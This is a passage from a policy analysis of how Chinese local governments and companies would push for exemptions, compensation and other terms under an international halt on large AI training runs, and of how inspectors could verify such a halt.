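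The state carriers can also press their case through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by the central government. SASAC assesses their managers partly on profit and on preserving the value of state assets, and local counterparts do the same for companies owned by cities and provinces. A halt would force some managers to report losses they did not cause. SASAC could ask for those losses to be left out of the assessments, which would cost Beijing nothing and give managers one less reason to delay complying.

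The National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a more public route. Its delegates include local officials and company heads, who can file proposals that ministries have to answer. Its Standing Committee ratifies important treaties. But the party leadership controls the agenda, so the congress is a better place to ask for a subsidy than to stop an agreement that Xi has approved.

### Experts and companies

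Experts can present a local interest as a national one. On the day of Xi's visit to Ulanqab, the party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an article by the network engineer Liu Yunjie, who wants a fast network that would let computing centers across China work together. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates a passage in which he calls computing power a matter of national security and warns that a shortage would constrain even defense. Liu is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a networking lab that Jiangsu province and the city of Nanjing set up in 2018. There is no sign that either government asked for the article, but an argument like this in such a prominent journal would be very useful to a province that wanted to defend its data centers.

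Liu also cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. If large training runs can match that result, remote centers have more training income to lose than one would expect from their location. Inspectors' work would also be harder, because a developer could spread a forbidden run over several sites.

Large companies can approach officials themselves. Scott Kennedy compared the steel, consumer electronics and software industries in *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005) and found that direct contact with officials was normal, while the importance of trade associations varied by industry. Companies in the same industry often wanted different things. Computing probably works similarly. Alibaba doesn't need an association to get a meeting at MIIT, but a private operator with 500 chips might have no other way to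 reach national officials.

Companies have already seen Beijing soften rules on AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI that would have made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued that July, required them to take effective measures to improve the data and exempted models not offered to the public. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how academics, company researchers and competing parts of the bureaucracy influence such rules.

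In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang puts more weight on what the government itself wants. She points out that the state invests in AI companies, supplies them and buys from them, so it has good reason to regulate them lightly. If she is right, the 2023 changes are weak evidence of lobbying power, because much of the government already wanted what the companies were asking for. Once China had decided to join a halt, companies would be asking officials to undermine a policy of the top leadership.

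### Influence after the decision

*More than Peripheral* (2018), Audrye Wong's study of Hainan and Yunnan, suggests that provinces can affect foreign policy even when they have no part in making it. In Wong's terms, a province can trailblaze by trying out a policy that the center later adopts, carpetbag by exploiting a national policy to get money for local aims, or resist by evading a policy it dislikes.

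All three could happen under a halt. Inner Mongolia might offer Ulanqab as a model inspection site before the NDRC had chosen any. A county might apply for conversion funds for a center that had never had customers. An official who wanted to keep a busy cluster running could register it late, describe its work as inference, or offer an empty hall for closure in its place, much as local governments seem to have offered idle plants during the steel and coal cuts. Hainan's long coast and Yunnan's long border gave them a direct role in foreign affairs. An inland province normally has no such role, but it would gain one if foreign inspectors came to its data centers.

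Beijing may be able to track computing more easily than it tracked small steel mills. The national computing platform now connects to platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions and has collected billions of monitoring records, according to UDN. Officials can check what a province reports about its idle capacity against those records. The platform would be less useful for finding a cluster that had never connected to it.

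### What each group would want

None of the groups in the table has published a position on a training halt. The entries are inferences from what each group owns, owes or sells.

| Group | Likely loss | Possible gain | Terms it would probably seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western hubs | Training work and planned projects | Chips moved in from smaller centers | Free inference; selection as monitored sites; cheap power |
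| Coastal provinces | Training by local technology companies | More inference close to users | High FLOP limits; exemptions for existing sites |
| State carriers | Some large training contracts | Customers of failing local centers | Control of monitored sites; relief from profit targets |
| Cloud companies | Part of the value of training clusters | Fewer small rivals; lower spending | Free inference; imported chips; no cap on cluster size |
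| Model developers | The chance to build a better model | More chips for existing users | High limits; freedom to adapt old models; a short halt |
| Chip makers | Orders for training chips | A larger share of inference orders | Purchase guarantees; continued curbs on imports |
| Landlords | Expansion plans and some rent | Tenants who have to move their chips | Protection of existing leases; approval of their sites |
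| Creditors | Repayments from weak centers | A rescue paid for by Beijing | Guarantees or debt swaps before any closure |

Ulanqab has more to lose than any other western city, though most of what it could lose is still in the future. It had 190 EFLOPS of computing capacity in August 2026, over 90 percent of it for AI, according to Xinhua. That AI capacity equaled about 8 percent of the national total in June. Lianhe Zaobao counted 89 projects there at the end of June, with a combined investment of more than 500 billion yuan and owners including Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Apple. By August the city had signed 109 projects, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026), and its computing industry had earned 5.68 billion yuan in eight months, up 40.3 percent from the year before.

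At that rate, full-year revenue would be about 8.5 billion yuan, or less than 2 percent of the promised investment. The ratio is a poor guide to profitability because most of the projects are unfinished, but it suggests that the city would fight for the right to finish its data centers. It could give up training more easily, since its development plan presents it as a base for both training and inference. A treaty that concentrated chips at a few large sites might even suit Ulanqab.

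Coastal governments would find it harder to present themselves as winners. Chen reports that Jiashan county's training center will double its capacity to about 30 EFLOPS when complete. A rule that exempted only sites already in operation would protect just the half already running. Jiashan would want the exemption to cover approved projects too, and so would every other local government with a half-built center. Some might hurry to start construction before the cut-off date.

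Model developers' interests in a halt would depend on how good their current models are. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had to stop accepting new subscribers on 19 July 2026, shortly after releasing Kimi K3, because it was short of computing power. A halt would let such a company use its training chips to serve more subscribers. A developer with a weaker model would lose its chance to catch up and would gain few users.

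Its rival Z.ai (智谱) would have more to write off. The company has built a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, and it owns or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by UDN. Only part of the center was running in July. Z.ai intended to develop its GLM models there, and could argue that a halt would punish the company that had done what Beijing wanted by buying domestic chips.

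Chip makers look more exposed on the stock market than in their order books. 赛格大道 estimates that Chinese factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for domestic chips is at least 4.2 million. If a quarter of that demand is for training and a halt removed all of it, orders for about 3.15 million chips would remain:

4.2 million × 0.75 = 3.15 million

The factories would still be unable to meet demand, though chips released from training would replace some new orders for a while, perhaps enough to close the remaining gap of 550,000 chips. Because of the shortage, Huawei, which has about 43 percent of the advanced production capacity, has less reason to oppose a halt than its size would suggest. A deal in which the United States agreed to sell China more Nvidia chips would be a far greater threat to its business.

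### Where their interests conflict

Cloud companies might ask for that deal. They already rent computing abroad because they can't get enough good chips at home. 赛格大道 puts investment in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing, and ByteDance's share at more than $2.1 billion. Under a global halt, those sites would face the same limits on training as sites in China. Cloud companies could accept the limits in return for imported inference chips, but Chinese chip makers would tell MIIT that these imports would ruin years of work toward self-reliance.

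Owners of idle centers might have reason to welcome a halt. For example, a local government might owe 200 million yuan on the 1,000-chip center described earlier, which loses 11.6 million yuan a year. Without a halt, the government would have to keep covering the losses or close the center and admit that the project failed. If a halt came with a national fund that paid 60 million yuan for each closed center, the government could cut its debt to 140 million yuan, end the operating losses, and blame the closure on a treaty.

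A local government that had benefited from the halt wouldn't say so in public. Compensation would depend on what the owner claimed to have lost, so even the owner of an empty hall would stress the customers it had been about to sign. Beijing would hear loud complaints even from places that had benefited, so it couldn't reliably judge the damage by the amount of protest.

Large cloud companies could gain from the same closures. Many small centers are in a price war, and if a national fund paid them to leave the market, rents would recover for the remaining owners. A cloud company could also recommend the closures on safety grounds, because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. Carriers might be less pleased, because Beijing could tell them to take over failing local centers, along with chips their customers don't want.

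Companies would also disagree about the level of the cap. Small developers might support one as high as 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would let them keep training while preventing the leading companies from advancing.

Almost every group would agree on keeping inference unrestricted. Western hubs, carriers, cloud companies, developers and landlords would depend on it for their remaining income, and creditors would depend on it for repayment. Pressure on Beijing would probably be divided and fairly weak if a treaty banned only large training runs, and much stronger and better coordinated if negotiators tried to restrict inference too. Owners would also resist any later attempt to tighten a training-only treaty, and by then they would have spent more money converting their centers.

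### Beijing's warnings to builders

Beijing was already trying to restrain local governments in the autumn of 2026, for reasons unrelated to a halt. In September the party newspaper Economic Daily criticized places for starting AI projects because others had. It said some officials treat how fast they launch projects as a measure of their performance, and it called on local governments to drop rules that protect local companies. UDN compared the pattern with the electric-car maker Neta, which built factories in several places with local subsidies and lost 18.3 billion yuan in three years.

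On 9 October the central authorities published guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. An accompanying Xinhua article acknowledged that some places had crowded blindly into fashionable industries and wasted resources. A week later, in Ulanqab, Xi said he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and eventually scatters. According to Newtalk's *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), he also criticized blind competition by places that ignore their own conditions. Although he chose to say this in a city full of data centers, he was speaking about the leading new industries in general.

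The most specific warning was the Study Times commentary of 25 November. According to a summary by the Hong Kong news agency ET Net, the commentary said that many local governments wanted an "admission ticket" to the computing industry. They secured land and resources early and bought chips without finding out what customers needed. Adapting software to those chips then proved slow and expensive. Technology companies, by contrast, were running their advanced chips at full load. The commentary argued that the market should decide where computing resources go.

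None of these statements opposes computing itself. During the same visit, Xi said the industry had broad prospects and told officials to finish the remaining projects on schedule. Study Times expected the industry to keep growing, and the three agencies published their plan for clusters of more than 10,000 chips the next day. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) promoted regional computing projects three days after Xi's warning. Beijing wants to reduce the number of bad centers while building more good ones, so the warnings do not show that it would accept a limit on the good ones.

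Local officials in a favored hub could easily take a warning against rushing in as a warning to their competitors. On the evening of Xi's visit, Xinhua quoted a deputy head of Inner Mongolia's planning commission, who promised "orderly" growth and said the region would become a national center for green computing. A manager from the data-center company VNET promised to keep building and to improve the quality of its projects. *知己、知位与知合* (何, 2026), a commentary by an associate professor at Jiangxi's provincial party school, used Ulanqab as the model of a place that knows its strengths.

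Xi's earlier warnings did not stop the boom, but they were much easier to ignore than an order to switch off a particular cluster would be. In March 2024 he told delegates at the annual legislative session to guard against rushing in and creating bubbles, and at the end of 2025 he asked why regions with such different conditions all chose the same work. Companies still won more large data-center contracts in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. A general warning sets no limit, deadline or penalty, and an official can always believe that it applies to someone else.

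One day before the Study Times article appeared, the authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law (Global Times, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades* notes that he had promoted AI and semiconductors as priorities for the city. The announcement named no companies, according to The Korea Times, and no evidence links the case to computing projects. Promoting AI was also national policy, so it is an unlikely reason to remove him.

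The case could still affect lobbying. Chen had a reputation for dealing openly with business. Trivium China's *Turmoil at the top* finds no evidence that this contributed to his fall, but says other officials may become more cautious about meeting executives. If they do, companies would have to rely more on ministries and experts. The investigation also weakens Shanghai's influence among national leaders. Bloomberg reports that Ma Xingrui, the former party chief of Xinjiang, has also come under investigation, so two of the six provincial leaders in the Politburo of 2022 are unlikely to argue for any province's or company's data centers.

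### Would past investment tie Beijing's hands?

China's spending on computing has created debts and interests that would make limits harder to accept, although money already spent is not itself a reason to continue. Local governments owe loans on the data centers, officials have built careers on them, and companies have planned years of products around them. Under a halt, Beijing would have to cover some of the debts or let local state companies default. It has also made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, so a reversal would embarrass the central government as well as local ones.

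The opposite view is that the center decides and localities adapt. Its supporters can point to how quickly earlier forced closures happened and how little officials resist in public. Shanghai's leaders met late at night after the announcement about Chen and promised "absolute loyalty" and close alignment with the center, according to The Korea Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026). That is weak evidence, because they would have made the same promise whatever they thought. Pledging loyalty is also free, whereas handing over a working cluster would cost a city money every month.

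The two views predict different behavior, and some of it would be visible before any treaty took effect.

| What to watch | If past investment binds Beijing | If the center decides |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that Chinese negotiators propose | Just above what existing clusters need | Based on risk or on what rivals accept |
| Compensation | Agreed before China signs | Small, and decided afterward |
| Projects that officials cancel first | Those with weak political backing | Those with few users or the wrong location |
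| Officials who miss a deadline | Keep their posts and get extensions | Lose their posts |
| Requests for exemptions | Most succeed | Few succeed, and for stated reasons |

National policy already calls for closer review of new projects in areas where more than half the racks are empty. Even without negotiations, researchers could check whether cities above that threshold had stopped getting permission to build if Beijing published occupancy by city along with each approval. They could also check whether heavily indebted cities or those with a leader in the Politburo received more exceptions than others. The public now has only national occupancy figures and scattered contract announcements, which are too coarse for either comparison.

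The evidence so far suggests that provinces and companies would probably have little effect on whether China joined a halt, but could have a large effect on the exemptions, the cost to Beijing, and how accurately local officials reported what their chips were doing. The estimated loss from a training-only halt, about $20 billion, is small enough for the central government to absorb, and the owners disagree about what they want. Xi's warnings have been too vague to show whether local governments would resist a firm order, but the mining ban suggests they would obey one at first.

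## Beijing's stated position, and the terms of a halt that would change the pressure

Beijing has never had to accept or refuse a training halt, because no agreement is on offer. Since September 2026, though, Chinese officials and advisers have responded to American executives who want the industry to slow down. The main Chinese objections are that China needs to develop and that limits could preserve the American lead. In their reported remarks, the officials and advisers have not mentioned money already spent on data centers.

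### What officials have said

On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI, which he said would require cooperation with China. But he also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

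Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development, and neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The reply sounds harsher in SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), where he accuses the American executives of "malicious competition". Neither report shows how Beijing would answer a proposal from another government on equal terms.

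The day before, an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times had been blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026), it claimed that his real aim was to contain China through technological barriers and control of the rules. An editorial is not a government position, but the Commerce Ministry used similar language in a related dispute. American agencies had accused Chinese developers of using distillation, which means training one model on another's output, to copy abilities from American models. The ministry called the claims groundless and said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

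Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September. He lists six, according to 金融界: hostile propaganda, automated cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, technological monopoly, strain on law and public order, and changes in warfare. Loss of human control over AI is not among his headings, although it is the main danger advocates of a halt want to prevent. Under technological monopoly, he describes countries that use their lead in computing and other technology to deny others advanced equipment in the name of national security.

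Chen does not mention the American calls for a slowdown, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He recommends more chip research and faster construction of the East Data West Computing network, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026). So one of the officials most worried about AI wants to expand infrastructure that a halt would partly idle.

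The government's third AI safety governance framework, published the same week, comes closer to the concerns behind a halt. It newly covers risks from autonomous agents, cyberattacks using the strongest models, and systems that might one day improve themselves, according to a Guardian report retold by the Greek outlet Enikos. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. The framework is good evidence that officials take these risks seriously, but it does not commit anyone to stop training.

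### The dialogue with Washington

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A day later Bessent said the two sides had agreed to a formal dialogue with an "incident line" and would try to agree on the leading dangers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit that week (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

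There has been little visible progress since then. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

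When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a narrower account from Bessent, who said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held their planned follow-up on AI in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026).

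None of these measures would limit training. Alerts, testing before release and rules on military use all apply to models that developers have already trained, so Chinese data-center owners have had no reason to oppose the dialogue.

### What the experts said

Three Chinese experts discussed the American proposals at a Hong Kong forum that was reported in early December. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organized the forum, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just published new essays on the pace of AI.

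"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, who was not speaking for the government. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao also directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which runs large computing facilities and so has an interest in continued training. There is no evidence that this interest explains his view, which is shared by people who have no such facilities to protect.

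Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, criticized calls to slow AI down, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. His standard would also count against many of China's local computing centers, which officials built without much evidence of demand. Gong supports mandatory incident reporting and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

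Xue Lan of Tsinghua warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If nobody can predict which model will rewrite its goals, regulators can apply Gao's rule only after training is finished. A limit on computation is cruder, but inspectors can enforce it during the training run.

### Does past investment explain the position?

Among analysts, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia comes closest to citing sunk investment as a reason for Beijing's position. He told the Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a core capability of national sovereignty, sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, and does not want to risk the progress it has made in catching up. But he was talking about progress in AI models and did not mention past spending on data centers.

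The order of events also suggests that investment was not the original reason for China's policy of rapid AI development. China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a 2017 national plan, and at the end of 2023 it still had only 60 intelligent computing centers. The policy led to the building boom, and the centers may now help to sustain the policy.

Rivalry alone might produce the same position. Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The United States doesn't have hundreds of idle municipal AI centers, so a government can reject a slowdown without having them. The comparison is weaker evidence about the role of investment in general, because American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centers.

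Sunk investment may influence officials even though they don't mention it. An official who argued that China must keep training because it had already bought the machines would be admitting that many of them were a mistake, which would be awkward while Xi is criticizing blind investment. The argument would also show foreign negotiators what to offer. An official worried about a province's bad loans could instead say "development" and mean the data centers, among other things. Owners who feared for their investments would probably complain in private.

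If Beijing refused a halt because it expected better models to make the economy richer and the army stronger, it would be protecting future benefits rather than past spending, even though it needs data centers to obtain those benefits. The benefits could easily be worth far more than the roughly $20 billion of equipment value that a training-only halt might strand. Past investment is therefore probably a secondary reason for China's position, and it probably affects the terms Beijing would demand more than whether it would negotiate.

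Negotiators could learn more about Beijing's objections by making specific offers than by studying its speeches. If Beijing rejected a halt that fully compensated owners, stranded investment would not be the main obstacle. The American lead would not be the whole explanation if Beijing refused equal limits that came with free access to foreign chips.

### Terms that would raise or lower the pressure

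The table shows how each term would affect Chinese groups and Beijing's objection about the American lead. The entries are inferences.

| Term | Who gains in China | Who loses in China | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference stays free | Cloud companies, carriers, western hubs | Developers with weaker models | Little |
| Existing training sites exempt | Owners of finished clusters | Half-built centers and growing hubs | Preserves it |
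| Limit on each training run | Developers below the cap | Leading developers | China can catch up as far as the cap |
| Limit on the number of chips | Owners of Nvidia chips | Huawei and its customers | Widens it |
| Compensation | Weak centers and their lenders | Central government budget | None |
| Access to foreign chips | Cloud companies and model developers | Chinese chip makers | Narrows it |
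| Short halt | Owners who can afford to wait | Young developers short of cash | Preserves it for a while |
| Open-ended halt | Owners who have already moved to inference | Sites built for training | May preserve it for years |

Leaving inference unrestricted would reduce domestic pressure the most, because nearly every group of owners would rely on inference for income. But it would also let Chinese developers distill American models into smaller ones that stay under the cap. American negotiators would probably try to forbid distillation, and Chinese developers would resist, because it would be one of the few ways left to improve their models.

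An exemption for existing training sites would please their owners but strengthen Beijing's stated objection. Suppose the United States has three times China's training capacity and doubles it every year, while China's grows by 146 percent a year, the recent growth rate of its AI capacity. After two years the ratio would fall to about two to one. If only today's sites could continue training, it would stay at three to one. The American figures are made up, but the result holds whenever the country that is behind grows faster.

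A cap on the number of chips would put China at a disadvantage, because Chinese-made chips are less powerful. Counting chips by computing power, as the MIRI draft does, would remove much of that disadvantage. A cap on FLOP per training run would set the same limit for every chip, since a slower chip would only take longer to reach it.

China's security officials might still prefer a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips without learning much about what they are used for, but checking the size of a training run may require access to software and records. Chen's essay lists foreign espionage and data leaks among the main dangers of AI, so his ministry would probably object to that access. Huawei and the security ministry could therefore want opposite terms.

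Beijing could compensate owners without help from any other country, but a badly designed fund would reward the worst investments. If a center cost 300 million yuan to build and lost 30 million in value because of the halt, a fund that repaid construction costs would give its owner ten times the loss. A fund that instead paid according to metered income in the year before the halt was announced would give little to centers that had no customers. That year would have to end before owners learned of the plan, or some would arrange sham rentals to raise their claims.

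**Foreign chips.** Relaxing export controls would do the most to address Beijing's complaint, and could be worth more to cloud companies than compensation. At the prices reported in October, a Chinese company that could buy a rack of Nvidia B300s at the foreign price would save $2.2 million. Savings on about 5,900 racks would total $13 billion, which equals the middle estimate of what a training-only halt would cost the four largest spenders. This calculation overstates the benefit, because few buyers pay the reported prices and legal imports would lower them. Chinese owners of scarce Nvidia chips would also lose resale value.

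Washington shows little sign of offering this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Bessent said after the meeting that restrictions on chip sales would continue. American officials would also worry that China might secretly use imported chips for training. A possible compromise would allow sales only to monitored inference sites, though Chinese chip makers would still lose orders.

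**Duration.** A one-year halt would cost an owner much less than an open-ended one, but the loss would be out of proportion to its length, because chips earn the most when they are new. The chip in the earlier example earned 10 units of rent in its first year and 25.3 over four years. If it sat idle for the first year, the owner would lose 40 percent of the four-year total. Renting it for inference at half price that year would cut the loss to 20 percent. If it earned half price for all four years, the loss would be 50 percent.

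Under a short, renewable halt, owners might keep their clusters ready for training and lobby hard before every renewal. An open-ended halt might provoke more opposition at first, but owners who had converted to inference would then have less reason to fight it. A short halt seems most likely after an accident. Su said the state's central control over critical infrastructure would help it intervene after a serious AI incident. Owners would also find it harder to object while the danger was obvious.

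Beijing could settle the owners' complaints largely by itself, through compensation, cheap power and the choice of inspection sites, but reducing the American lead would require concessions from Washington. A treaty could therefore satisfy nearly every province and company in China and still be unacceptable to the central government.

### Idle centers as a cheap concession

Surplus capacity gives Chinese negotiators something to offer that would cost little. Suppose Beijing promised to close 200 of its 500 intelligent computing centers, each with 500 chips a third as fast as an H100:

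200 × 500 × ⅓ ≈ 33,000 H100s, or about 33 EFLOPS

That would be 40 percent of the centers but only 1.3 percent of the country's 2,592 EFLOPS. If customers were using 30 percent of those chips, closing the centers would stop work equal to 0.4 percent of national capacity. The closures would hardly affect the most advanced models, because their developers train on large clusters elsewhere. Beijing might have closed some of these centers anyway, to deal with their losses.

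Other states should therefore value such an offer by the training it would prevent, because the number of sites and their rated capacity would both make it look too generous. They should also ask what happens to the chips. If Beijing moved all 100,000 to one place and ran them at half their rated speed, a training run could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours and 10²⁶ in 70 days. Mixing brands would make the cluster much slower, but closing centers without tracking their chips could still increase China's ability to train large models.

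An offer to close empty centers is also weak evidence that Beijing would accept real limits, because Beijing might want to close them anyway. Letting inspectors into a busy cluster at Alibaba or ByteDance would be stronger evidence, because it would put valuable work at risk.

### Hundreds of sites to inspect

Closing small centers would do more to ease verification than to limit training. Inspecting all 500 centers every quarter would take 2,000 visits a year. If a four-person team managed 40 visits a year, the task would need 50 teams, or 200 people. Covering all 1,129 computing facilities on the national monitoring platform would take about 450 people. If the chips were in 50 large sites instead, 15 teams would be enough even if each visit took three times as long.

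Scattered sites would also make declarations less reliable. A county company with few technical staff may not know which chips work or where it has lent them. If 5 percent of 500 declarations contained honest mistakes, inspectors would have 25 discrepancies to investigate in the first round, and deliberate cheating could be hard to pick out among them. But a sudden rise in electricity use would stand out at an idle site, which normally draws little power.

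Inspectors might not need to visit every small center so often. A center with 500 of the chips assumed above, running at half its rated speed, would need nearly five months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 38 years to reach 10²⁶. Under the higher cap, small centers would matter only if a run combined many of them. The network engineer Liu Yunjie's claim about training across distant sites suggests that such runs may be possible.

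Random visits work well against that method. If a developer secretly used 20 of the 500 centers and inspectors visited 50 at random each quarter, the inspectors would have about a 12 percent chance of missing all 20 in one quarter and less than a 2 percent chance over two, assuming a visit always exposes the training. Random visits would be much weaker under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because one small site could exceed that cap by itself and would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a visit in any quarter. Other states would therefore have good reason to want small centers closed if the cap were low, provided that inspectors could follow the chips to their next location.
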